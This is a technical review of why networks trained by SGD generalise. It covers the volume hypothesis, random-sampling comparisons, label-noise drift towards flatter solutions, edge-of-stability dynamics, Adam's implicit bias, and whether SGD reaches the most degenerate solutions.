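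Suppose we draw points uniformly from the square where w₁ and w₂ both lie between −1 and 1, keep those with loss below ε, and assign each to the axis that gradient descent would take it to. About 20% go to the less degenerate axis when ε is 10⁻⁶ and about 7% when ε is 10⁻¹², and the share tends to zero as ε does. If we instead start gradient descent from random points in the square, the share is about 35% however long we train. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps 2w₁² − w₂² constant, so every starting point with w₂² > 2w₁² goes to the less degenerate axis. The starting distribution therefore determines this share, and the extra low-loss volume near the other axis doesn't affect it.

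Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds noise to gradient descent so that, in principle, it samples from the posterior. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) note in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that this would take unrealistically long for deep networks.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, gives the classical case in which SGD itself approximates Bayesian sampling, assuming quadratic minima. For a one-parameter example, suppose the loss is ½hw², where h is the curvature, and the gradient noise has constant variance s². With step size η, each step multiplies w by (1 − ηh) and adds noise of variance η²s². For small steps, the variance of w settles at about ηs²/(2h). If we ignore the prior, the posterior variance is 1/(nh), so the two variances match when η = 2/(ns²).

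With many parameters, a single step size can make the distribution of SGD's iterates match the posterior in every direction only if the gradient noise is equally strong in all of them. If the noise variance is instead proportional to the curvature, the iterates spread equally far in every direction, whereas the posterior is ten times narrower in a direction with a hundred times the curvature.

The quadratic assumption also removes the differences in degeneracy we want to study, because it gives every minimum the same LLC. An unused direction has no slope to hold w in place, so noise would make w wander indefinitely. If a network fits every example exactly under squared error, every example's gradient is zero, so without label noise there is no gradient noise.

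Scherlis and Belrose give another reason for thinking that SGD is not Bayesian in detail. They show that when gradient descent on a quadratic loss starts from random Gaussian parameters, the parameters concentrate exponentially faster along steep directions than along shallow ones. For example, if two directions have curvatures 1 and 0.1, then after a training time of 10 (the step size times the number of steps) the variances along them are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and 0.14. The ratio between these is more than 60 million, whereas in the posterior it never exceeds 10.

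They therefore propose a weaker claim, the basin volume hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, SGD's chance of ending in each low-loss region is proportional to the region's prior weight, but its results within a region need not follow the prior. The proportionality between regions would come from the random starting point. This is a conjecture, and the loss w₁²w₂⁴ is a small counterexample if we count the two axes as separate regions.

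### A bias built into the architecture

A network's architecture can favour simple functions before training, because some functions correspond to far more parameter settings than others. In the network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, if a and b are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the product ab lands between −0.1 and 0.1 about 33% of the time, and between 0.8 and 1 only about 1% of the time, although the two ranges are equally wide. Functions close to zero are common because ab is small whenever either parameter is close to zero.

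Larger networks have a similar bias. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews the evidence. In 2019 Pérez and colleagues found that the probability of a random network computing a given function varies by orders of magnitude, and falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's description. In *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues again found that the probability falls roughly exponentially with measures of complexity. When they moved the networks towards a "chaotic" regime, the bias weakened and the networks generalised worse. This is good evidence that the architecture's bias matters, but the optimiser may also contribute.

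In an earlier paper, *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021), Mingard and colleagues compared functions rather than parameters. They took as their prior the distribution of functions that randomly initialised networks compute, and argued that SGD finds functions with roughly the probabilities that Bayesian sampling with this prior would give. If so, most of the preference for simplicity comes from the architecture rather than the optimiser. Pakman and colleagues object that the argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks, and doesn't directly apply to the finite networks people use.

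Such a bias would also help explain why networks do well on new data. Suppose a randomly drawn network computes the correct function with probability p. Drawing until a network fits the data then takes at most about 1/p draws on average, so this in effect chooses from a list of about 1/p functions. The number of examples needed to choose well from a finite list grows only with the logarithm of its length. If p is one in a million and there are 1,000 examples, the standard bound puts the error rate below about 1.7% with 95% confidence, and this bound does not depend on the number of parameters. Pakman and colleagues credit the argument to 2024 papers by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues.

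### Drawing random networks until one fits

The most direct way to test whether SGD contributes to the preference for simple solutions is to find solutions without it, as Chiang and colleagues did in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022). Their "guess and check" procedure repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. This amounts to exact Bayesian sampling with a likelihood of one for networks that make no training errors and zero for all others.

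Chiang and colleagues reported that, at equal values of a normalised training loss, these networks did about as well on test data as networks trained by SGD. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that solutions which generalise well occupy much more of parameter space than those which generalise badly. On this view, SGD's own bias is secondary.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the similar results to the starting weights Chiang and colleagues had used for SGD. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, to tell handwritten zeros from sevens in MNIST. With 16 training images, they collected 2,000 networks by each method. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard, smaller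 starting weights, SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3%, while guess and check's did not change.

Large starting weights make the network's outputs large, so the loss is already tiny once every training image is on the correct side of the boundary between the classes. SGD then almost stops, and the boundary may pass very close to some of the images. Guess and check is unaffected because multiplying all of a layer's weights by a positive number does not change which class a ReLU network chooses.

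In another test, Peleg and Hein took 500 networks found by guess and check and continued training them with SGD. The networks' average test accuracy rose from 82.5% to 95%, even though they had already classified every training image correctly. The networks did not improve by moving along the zero-loss set, because the experiment used cross-entropy, which stays above zero even when every classification is correct. Training on this loss continues to push the decision boundary away from the training images. Peleg and Hein measured this margin but not degeneracy.

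They then varied the width of the networks, with up to 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The LeNet versions for MNIST ranged from 269 to 43,746 parameters. SGD improved with width. Guess and check stayed about the same, as did the fraction of random networks that fitted the data, apart from a slight improvement among the narrower networks on CIFAR-10. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD.

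Depth had a different effect from width. Peleg and Hein compared LeNet versions with two to five layers, which had between 198 and 4,753 parameters on MNIST. As they added layers, guess and check always did worse, and SGD either did worse or stayed level. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture because both methods followed similar trends. They found similar results when they repeated the width and depth comparisons with a fully connected network and a small residual network. They caution that depth may well help when there is more data.

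### Larger training sets

Guess and check becomes impossibly slow as the training set grows. A function that labelled images at random would get 16 two-class labels right once in 65,536 tries, and 32 right once in 4.3 billion. With 600 images in ten classes, it would succeed once in 10⁶⁰⁰ tries. Random networks do not have exactly these odds, but the number of tries needed still grows exponentially.

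Pakman and colleagues reached 600 images by estimating how many networks fit well without relying on chance to find them. They restricted every weight to −1 or +1 and used convolutional networks with about 76,000 or 152,000 weights. Let g(A, Q) be the number of weight settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, moves through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time. It uses its current estimate of g to accept each move with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if that ratio exceeds 1. At each step it also raises the estimate for the current pair (A, Q), which makes it less likely to return to that pair. Once it visits all pairs about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts. The longest run took 645 hours.

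Randomly sampling from the settings that fit all the training data would almost always produce the test accuracy Q that the most settings share. Pakman and colleagues compared this accuracy with those reached by SGD and by full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at each step. The table gives test accuracies for their basic network on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset made up of clothing images.

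| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture's bias becomes more important as the training set grows. SGD's accuracy advantage over random sampling shrank a lot between 30 and 300 training images, but between 300 and 600 it grew in three of the six combinations of network and dataset.

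Measuring the gap in percentage points may also exaggerate the trend, because accuracies have less room to differ as they approach 100%. With 30 MNIST images, the basic network's error rate under random sampling was 1.7 times its error rate under full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 images it was 2.2 times. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So these results don't show that random sampling would catch up with gradient training with more data.

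*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, at low training loss, the most common networks in parameter space often matched or outperformed those that carefully tuned SGD found. The paper used simulation methods from molecular dynamics to estimate how much of parameter space has each combination of training loss and test performance. Pakman and colleagues describe these experiments as using large training sets. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had found something similar in a much smaller case, a fully connected network that separates points on spirals, where the most common networks that fitted the data had very high test accuracy.

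### Why the results may not carry over to large networks

The experiments suggest that more data favours the volume explanation, but extra width seems to weaken it. In the published version of their paper, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), Yang and colleagues report a larger advantage for the most common networks when the networks are narrow. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky study matrix factorisation, in which a product of matrices must reproduce a target from partial information. They prove that guess and check generalises worse as the matrices get wider, and that it is inferior to gradient descent. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, however, random sampling generally did slightly better in the wider network.

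Large modern networks are wide and train on a lot of data, so the two trends oppose each other, and we cannot tell from small experiments which is stronger. The effect of depth is no easier to extrapolate. Alexander and colleagues prove that guess and check improves with depth in their setting, and it also did so in the spiral experiment. Peleg and Hein found the opposite, and Pakman and colleagues found mixed effects.

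A further difficulty is that with many parameters, small differences in width become enormous differences in volume. If one low-loss region is 1% wider than another in every direction, it has about 21,000 times the volume with 1,000 parameters, and about 10⁴³²¹ times the volume with a million. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why flat minima might dominate, since doubling the width in each of N directions multiplies the volume by 2^N. But SGD takes far too few steps to visit regions in proportion to their volumes. Which region it reaches depends on where it starts, and a region with far more low-loss volume need not be reached from a correspondingly larger share of starting points.

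### Volumes around trained networks

Even when a network is too large for random sampling, researchers can estimate the volume around a solution that training has found. Scherlis and Belrose start at the trained parameters, pick a random direction, and measure how far they can move before the network's output probabilities change by more than a set amount. They combine the distances from many directions into a volume, weighted by the Gaussian distribution used to draw the starting weights. The result estimates the chance that weights drawn from that distribution give a network that behaves like the trained one.

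For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate a chance of one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about a factor of 10¹² for each parameter. Such estimates are hard to get right because a few very long directions can account for most of the volume, and random directions usually miss them. The simplest version of the estimator is typically too low by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by using data from the optimiser to favour flatter directions, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true value.

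They also compared two versions of ConvNeXt, an image classifier with 3.4 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and the other with an extra loss term that rewarded bad performance on a separate set of images. This produces a "poisoned" network that fits its training data but generalises badly. The poisoned network had the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. Huang and colleagues had found the same in smaller networks in 2020.

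This shows that at least some bad solutions are small, but not that SGD normally avoids them for that reason. SGD readily found the poisoned solution once the loss rewarded it. Also, the LLC describes the surroundings of a single solution, whereas the chance of finding a type of solution by random sampling depends on the total volume of all solutions of that type. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* points out that a type could be common because it has many separate examples, each with a modest volume.

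We also learn little about degeneracy itself from the volumes that Scherlis and Belrose measured. When they varied the permitted change in behaviour, the volume scaled with an exponent of about half the number of parameters, as in an ordinary quadratic bowl. The differences between networks therefore seem to come from the width of the bowl, which the LLC does not measure. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that they saw no lower exponent because they measured changes in behaviour instead of changes in training loss, and because the Gaussian weighting cuts off flat directions.

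A better test of the volume hypothesis would compare the volume of each type of solution with the volume of starting points from which SGD reaches it. Scherlis and Belrose propose a similar measurement as future work.

### Training without gradient noise

If the optimiser does add to the preference for simple solutions, gradient noise could be the cause. Geiping and colleagues tested this in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2022) by computing every gradient on the whole training set. According to Peleg and Hein's summary, gradient descent without batch noise can perform comparably to SGD if it includes explicit regularisation, which means extra terms or constraints that discourage some solutions. Noise is therefore not essential for good performance on new data. But the regularisation may be replacing an effect of the noise, so the result doesn't show that noise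 has no effect.

Pakman and colleagues also compared full-batch gradient descent with SGD and random sampling, using three networks, two datasets and three training-set sizes. Full-batch gradient descent had a higher average test accuracy than SGD in 16 of the 18 cases, although the differences were often smaller than the variation between runs. It outperformed random sampling in all 18, by 5 to 30 percentage points. In these small binary networks, then, most of the optimiser's advantage over random sampling came from following the gradient and did not require noise.

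Both comparisons measure test accuracy, which can stay the same while a network's degeneracy changes. Full-batch gradient descent without regularisation stops once it reaches the zero-loss set, so any further movement must come from noise or from an added term such as weight decay.

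## How does gradient noise move a network that already fits its data?

We can work out the main mechanism exactly in the two-parameter network from the earlier examples. The network multiplies its input by u and then by v. Every input is 1 and the target is 1, so the network fits when uv = 1. We use half the squared error as the loss, L = ½(uv − 1)², so the curvatures along the curve uv = 1 are half those given earlier. The sharpness at a point on the curve is u² + v².

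### Two weights and one target

Let r be the residual, meaning the output minus the target. The gradient of the loss is rv for u and ru for v, so a step of size η takes u to u − ηrv and v to v − ηru. If we square both and subtract, the terms in ηruv cancel and leave

new (u² − v²) = (1 − η²r²) · old (u² − v²).

This identity is exact. The quantity u² − v² measures how much the two weights differ in size, and any step with a small nonzero residual brings their sizes closer together.

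With clean labels, the residual goes to zero as the network fits the data, and the drift stops. Starting from u = 2 and v = 0 with η = 0.01, training shrinks u² − v² by only about 0.1% in total, and the network stops near (2.06, 0.49).

With label noise, a coin toss sets the target at each step to 1.5 or 0.5. Once uv is close to 1, the residual stays at about ±0.5. Each step then multiplies u² − v² by 1 − 0.01² × 0.5² = 0.999975, so it halves roughly every 28,000 steps. The drift continues until u and v are equal in size. The table shows a network that starts at (2, 0.5), where it already fits the data.

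| Steps | u | v | Sharpness (u² + v²) | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 4.25 | 1/2 |
| 27,700 | 1.52 | 0.66 | 2.74 | 1/2 |
| 55,500 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 2.21 | 1/2 |
| 138,600 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 2.00 | 1/2 |

The table ignores the small fluctuations of uv around 1, which speed up the drift by 1 to 2%.

The sharpness falls by more than half, but the LLC stays at 1/2, its value everywhere on this curve. A network can therefore drift to flatter solutions without drifting to more degenerate ones. An LLC estimate could still fall a little along this path, because a strong pull towards the starting point makes the estimator sensitive to sharpness.

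### Why noise without a direction causes a steady drift

Label noise makes the parameters drift along the zero-loss set, even though the noise averages to zero and the loss has no slope along the set. If we picture the set as the floor of a valley, the noise keeps pushing the parameters up one side or the other. From either side, a gradient step mostly moves them back to the floor, but it also moves them slightly towards the part where the valley is wider. These slight movements add up because they have the same direction on both sides, while the pushes to either side cancel on average.

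*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes the two time scales, which depend on the step size η. Across the valley, the parameters fluctuate by an amount proportional to √η and stop depending on their earlier position within about 1/η steps. Along the valley, they move a distance proportional to η² per step, so travelling a noticeable distance takes about 1/η² steps. In the two-weight network, cutting the step size from 0.01 to 0.001 lengthens the half-life from 28,000 steps to 2.8 million.

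Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. The theorem concerns the squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to its parameters, averaged over the training examples. A zero-loss solution attracts SGD with label noise only if it locally minimises this average among zero-loss solutions. When the loss is half the squared error, the average equals the trace of the Hessian on the zero-loss set. For the two-weight network, this average is u² + v².

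Their analysis covers only about η^(−1.6) steps, in which the parameters move a distance of order η^0.4. That distance shrinks to nothing as the step size does. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, joined many such short stretches together. They proved that SGD with label noise of variance σ² and batch size B comes close to a stationary point of

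L + (ησ²/B)·R,

where each eigenvalue h of the Hessian contributes −(1/2η)·log(1 − ηh/2) to R. For small steps this contribution is about h/4, so R is a quarter of the trace. For larger steps, R penalises the largest eigenvalues disproportionately. Larger steps and smaller batches strengthen the effect, and so does momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. At the common momentum setting of 0.9, the penalty is ten times as strong.

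Li and colleagues followed the parameters' whole path over about 1/η² steps. In the limit of small steps, label noise moves the parameters along the zero-loss set in the direction that lowers the trace fastest. For the two-weight network, their equation gives a decay rate of η²σ² per step for u² − v², which matches the identity. For larger steps, *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026) derives a rate of η²σ²/(1 − η) in a similar two-factor model, which is 1% faster at η = 0.01.

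These results give the direction of the drift, but they don't always show that it reaches the flattest solution. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that it does for one class of networks, where label-noise SGD gets close to the lowest trace anywhere on the zero-loss set, again in a number of steps proportional to 1/η².

### What the theory assumes

Li and colleagues assume that the loss has three continuous derivatives, which rules out the kinks of ReLU networks. They also assume that the zero-loss set is a smooth surface and that the Hessian has the same rank M at every point on it. The loss near each point is then a quadratic bowl in M directions and constant in the others, so the LLC is M/2 everywhere on this surface.

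The theory assumes that all the solutions are equally degenerate, so it cannot be used to determine whether SGD prefers more degenerate ones. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, drops this assumption for spherical noise, which is equally strong in every direction.

The result also depends on the type of noise. With label noise and squared error, the covariance of the gradient noise on the zero-loss set is proportional to the Hessian, so the noise has no component along the set and the movement is pure drift. Other noise can have such a component, which adds a random walk. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023) modelled the movement of a two-layer linear network along the set of minimum loss as diffusion, with the network learning continually from a stream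 of examples. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which SGD with batch noise circulates forever. No fixed quantity can keep falling in that case, so SGD noise does not always lower sharpness.

### When lower sharpness means a sparser solution

In the two-weight network, the drift doesn't change the function, but it can when many functions fit the data, as in a linear model with more coefficients than examples. Suppose we write each coefficient as βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ² and train the u's and v's. If the features all have the same mean square, the trace of the Hessian is proportional to the sum of uⱼ² + vⱼ². For a given βⱼ, the smallest value of uⱼ² + vⱼ² is |βⱼ|, reached when one of the two weights is zero. Label noise therefore pushes towards the fitting solution with the smallest sum of |βⱼ|, which statisticians have long used to find sparse solutions.

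In *Shape Matters* (2020), HaoChen, Lee and colleagues proved a version of this for the simpler form βⱼ = vⱼ². If only k of the d true coefficients are nonzero, label-noise SGD recovers them from a number of examples proportional to k², up to logarithmic factors, however large the starting weights. Li and colleagues reduced this to a constant multiple of k·log d, using a constant step size and allowing negative coefficients. For k = 10 and d = 10,000, k·log d is about 92.

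Li and colleagues compared this with gradient descent from very large starting weights, where the weights hardly need to move and the network behaves like an ordinary linear model. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 coefficients, its expected error is at least 90% of the error from always predicting zero. But gradient descent without noise also favours sparse solutions in this network if the starting weights are small, so label noise compensates for large starting weights but is not the only way to reach a sparse solution.

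The solution with the smallest sum also lies outside the theory's smooth surface. Li and colleagues exclude all points where any uⱼ or vⱼ is zero, but the drift leads toward such points. At these points, the rank of the Hessian drops from the number of examples to at most k, the number of nonzero coefficients. This does not show that the LLC drops too, because the loss may still rise, more slowly, along directions with zero curvature.

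Spherical noise does not have the same effect. HaoChen and colleagues proved that, in their model, gradient descent with added spherical noise has no stable distribution when the true coefficients are all zero and there are at most a third as many examples as coefficients. The two-weight network shows how this can happen. When u is large, the range of v with low loss has a width proportional to 1/u. The total of these widths over all u is infinite, so the noise can always carry the parameters further out along the curve.

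HaoChen and colleagues found a similar contrast when they trained VGG19, a large image classifier, on the CIFAR-100 photographs. Large-batch training did worse than small-batch training. Adding label noise improved the large-batch result by about 15%, enough to close the gap, whereas Gaussian noise at its best strength improved it by only about 2%.

### Batch noise without label noise

Ordinary training uses fixed labels, so the gradient noise from batch sampling vanishes once the network fits every example exactly. This noise can therefore affect the solution only before that point.

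Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, worked out this effect for the model with βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², treating SGD as a continuous random process. They showed that SGD reaches the solution noiseless training would reach from smaller starting weights. These effective starting weights shrink exponentially with the step size times the total loss accumulated over training, so slower convergence gives a stronger preference for sparsity. In their experiment with 40 examples and 100 coefficients, 5 of which were truly nonzero, SGD reached a better solution than gradient descent from starting weights of various sizes.

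The identity for u² − v² has the same form. A whole run multiplies u² − v² by about exp(−η²·Σr²), where Σr², the sum of squared residuals, is twice the accumulated loss. This sum is finite with clean labels but grows without limit with label noise. Pesme and colleagues therefore explain how batch noise selects among the solutions, but not why a network would keep simplifying after reaching one.

The two kinds of noise are not sharply distinct. Blanc and colleagues point out that label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset with two copies of every example, one with its target raised and one with it lowered by the same amount. No network can fit both copies, so the gradients never vanish. They suggest, as a direction for research, that data that are hard enough to fit might have the same effect without added noise, but they do not prove it.

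### Large steps without noise

Large steps can also keep the residual from decaying. Near the curve uv = 1, a step of gradient descent with clean labels multiplies the residual by about 1 − η(u² + v²). At (2, 0.5) with η = 0.5, this factor is −1.125, so even a tiny residual changes sign and grows by 12.5% at every step. By the identity, u² − v² shrinks as this continues, and so does the sharpness. Once the sharpness is below 2/η = 4, the residual decays to zero and the network stops moving.

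The same limit applies to gradient descent on any loss, since a minimum is stable only if its largest curvature, called the sharpness, is below 2/η. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes how deep networks often train at this limit, known as the edge of stability. When the sharpness exceeds 2/η, the parameters oscillate along the steepest direction, which slowly moves them towards lower sharpness. This happens even when every step uses the full training set, so it doesn't require gradient noise.

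Recent theory tries to replace the jagged path of gradient descent with a smooth one. The "central flow" follows the gradient but stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η. It was first derived heuristically. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives it as a formal limit of gradient descent, assuming that the loss consists of a steep valley and a much gentler slope along it. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds an equation for the size of the oscillation. On a small convolutional network, the resulting model reproduced how the sharpness first overshoots 2/η and then settles, which the central flow leaves out. When several eigenvalues had reached 2/η, the sharpness in real gradient descent settled somewhat above it.

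Large steps limit the sharpness but do not keep lowering it. In the two-weight network, label noise lowers the sharpness to its minimum of 2, whereas a step size of 0.5 only forces it below 4, and neither changes the LLC.

Large steps can make a solution more or less sparse, depending on the data. *Mind the Drift* (2026) finds that, in diagonal linear networks with small starting weights, large steps add two terms to the sum of |βⱼ| that training minimises. One penalises the size of each coefficient, with a separate weight for each. The other depends on the coefficient's sign and can offset the first, but only if it acts in the opposite direction and is large enough.

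### Following networks long after they fit

Damian and colleagues tested whether label noise can move a realistic network by starting from solutions that fit every training image but did badly on new ones. They used ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. They produced one starting point with full-batch gradient descent, which reached 76% test accuracy, and the other by training first on random labels and then on the true ones, which reached 48%.

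Damian and colleagues then continued training with randomly changed labels. The trace of the Hessian fell and test accuracy rose. From the first starting point, test accuracy matched that of ordinary SGD with a random start, and from the second it came within 1%. This is strong evidence that label noise can move a network out of a bad solution that already fits the data. They measured the trace but not the LLC, so we do not know whether the LLC fell as well.

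Experiments in simpler models show the slow phase more directly. Blanc and colleagues fitted a curve to one-dimensional data with a two-layer ReLU network. With label noise, the network first came close to zero training error and then, much more slowly, straightened the curve until its length was about 4.3. A separate run without label noise ended with a curve of length about 5.2. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) trained a product of matrices to match partial measurements of a target. Label noise lowered both the trace and the product's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values and tends to be small for low-rank matrices. Batch noise alone led to solutions with much larger test loss. The nuclear norm can fall without any change in rank, so its decline does not show that the LLC fell.

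The most extensive study comes from neuroscience. In *Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization*, Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak (2024) asked why neurons in animals slowly change what they respond to even when behaviour stays the same. They simulated an agent moving along a corridor and trained a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units to predict what the agent would see next. At each step they used the full gradient and added Gaussian noise to the parameters.

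The loss dropped quickly and then stayed level. Over a much longer period, the fraction of units that responded to any input declined, and the remaining units carried more information about the agent's position. Ratzon and colleagues repeated the experiment with other tasks, activation functions and learning rules, for 1,151 simulations in all. In nearly every one, the network learned quickly, then made a much slower directed movement among solutions with low loss. Networks trained by gradient descent without noise did not change after they first converged.

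How the network became simpler depended on the kind of noise. Noise added to the parameters lowers the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues. Because the logarithm is steepest near zero, small eigenvalues shrink fastest, and many reached zero as units went silent. Label noise lowers the sum of the eigenvalues themselves. In simulations with label noise, this sum fell and units responded to fewer inputs, but fewer units went completely silent than with parameter noise.

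The weights of a silent ReLU unit can change without affecting the loss, so the simulations with parameter noise are evidence that degeneracy grows after fitting, not just that sharpness falls. But Ratzon and colleagues added that noise by hand, and its structure differs from that of batch noise. They also counted zero eigenvalues rather than measuring the LLC.

In larger networks, activity can become sparser for reasons other than gradient noise. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) traces the sparsity to a steady drift of the weights towards negative values, caused by the interaction between the activation function, the normalisation layers and the loss. Sparse activity in a transformer is therefore weak evidence that noise has simplified the network, unless there is a comparison without noise.

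Ratzon and colleagues also analysed four datasets of hippocampal recordings from mice and rats. As the animals gained experience of an environment, fewer cells were active or had a preferred location, and the active ones became more informative. In a fifth dataset, from mice that had known the environment for six to nine days, neither measure changed. These results fit their proposal that a directed phase gives way to an undirected random walk, but they do not identify the brain's learning rule.

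### Adam and language models

Most large networks train with Adam, which scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) extends the theory of slow drift to Adam. With label noise, SGD lowers the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, whereas Adam lowers the sum of their square roots. For the two-weight network, Adam's sum is |u| + |v|, which falls from 2.5 at (2, 0.5) to 2 at (1, 1), where SGD also ends.

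SGD and Adam can favour different solutions when there is more than one parameter. Diagonal entries of 4 and 0 have the same sum as 2 and 2, but their square roots add up to 2 instead of 2.83. Adam reduces the sum of the square roots, so it tends to concentrate the curvature in a few parameters. This gives sparser solutions in models where the parameters match the structure of the problem. Low rank does not depend on individual parameters in this way, and Adam did no better than SGD in deep matrix factorisation. Adam therefore has its own drift, and results about SGD do not carry over to it unchanged. Ratzon and colleagues found that units went silent under Adam even without added noise, and they suggest that Adam's rescaling acts as a source of noise near zero loss.

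Language models rarely reach zero loss, because the same text can continue in many ways. Gradient noise therefore persists, much as it does with Blanc and colleagues' pairs of conflicting examples. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, the effect of random label changes can be calculated exactly. Suppose there are ten classes and each label changes to a random other class 20% of the time. *Why (and When) does Local SGD Generalize Better than SGD?* (2023) shows that the loss is then lowest when the network gives the true class a probability of 80% and each of the others about 2.2%. At this minimum, the covariance of the gradient noise equals the Hessian, which is the condition under which the drift lowers its trace.

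Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, proved that ordinary batch noise makes SGD prefer flatter minima in language models. On simplified datasets, they also produced models with the same, statistically optimal loss but different flatness, for example by continuing training after the loss had converged. This is the closest evidence that the drift occurs in language models without artificial label noise, but it again concerns flatness rather than degeneracy.

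A full-size language model usually stops training while its loss is still falling, so it may never reach the set of minima that the theory describes. The drift is also a second-order effect, so under SGD, lowering the step size tenfold towards the end of training slows ordinary descent tenfold and the drift a hundredfold. Nobody has yet extended the most detailed recent account of label noise, *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026), to nonlinear networks or classification, and language models involve both.

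## Does SGD end at the most degenerate solution it can reach?

The slow-drift theory in the previous section assumes that every point on the zero-loss set is equally degenerate. If degeneracy varies along the set, SGD could in principle move from a less degenerate solution to a more degenerate one without raising the loss. *My impression of singular learning theory*, an online essay, objects that no known mechanism would attract SGD to the most degenerate points.

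Larsson has since described such a mechanism, but only for noise that is equally strong in every direction. Experiments with SGD's batch noise show that SGD can stop before reaching the most degenerate solution, even when nothing blocks its path.

### Equal noise in every direction

Larsson studies a continuous version of gradient descent, dX = −β∇V dt + √2 dB, where V is the loss and dB is Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction. The process starts on the zero-loss set. As β grows, the gradient term dominates the noise, so the parameters can move along this set but cannot leave it.

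One case of his worked example is V = x₁⁴x₂², which is the loss w₁²w₂⁴ from earlier sections with the parameters swapped. Away from the origin, the LLC is therefore 1/2 on the line x₂ = 0 and 1/4 on the line x₁ = 0.

Suppose the parameters start on the line x₂ = 0. Noise makes x₂ fluctuate around zero, and its fluctuations reach a steady distribution before x₁ changes much. βV then averages 1/2 whatever x₁ is, for the same reason that a quadratic direction adds 1/2 to an LLC estimate. The slope of V along x₁ is 4V/x₁, so the average push on x₁ is −2/x₁.

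This push grows without limit near the origin. In Larsson's units, the average time to reach the origin from a distance x₁ is x₁²/2, where one unit of time is 1/η² steps of size η. At the origin the parameters enter the line x₁ = 0, where βV averages 1/4. The push towards the origin on this line is −1/(2x₂), which is too weak to hold the parameters at the origin, so they keep moving up and down the line.

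In the limit, they never return to the line x₂ = 0, because its low-loss strip becomes vanishingly narrow compared with the strip around x₁ = 0 as β grows.

If the two powers are equal, as in x₁²x₂², the push along either line is −1 divided by the distance from the origin, and the parameters reach the origin and stop. The origin has the same LLC as the lines but a multiplicity of 2, so the process can also stop at a point with a higher multiplicity but no lower LLC.

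Larsson extends this picture to any real-analytic loss, meaning one that a convergent power series describes near every point. He divides the zero-loss set into layers by LLC, and by multiplicity where the LLCs are equal. He then constructs a random motion on each layer. The motion can end only by leaving the region under study or by touching a more degenerate layer. He proves that the Dirichlet form of the noisy gradient process, which determines how the process moves, converges after rescaling to the Dirichlet form of this motion.

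This suggests that the parameters pass through increasingly degenerate layers. Larsson proposes that they end in the most degenerate layer they can reach by moving continuously through the zero-loss set.

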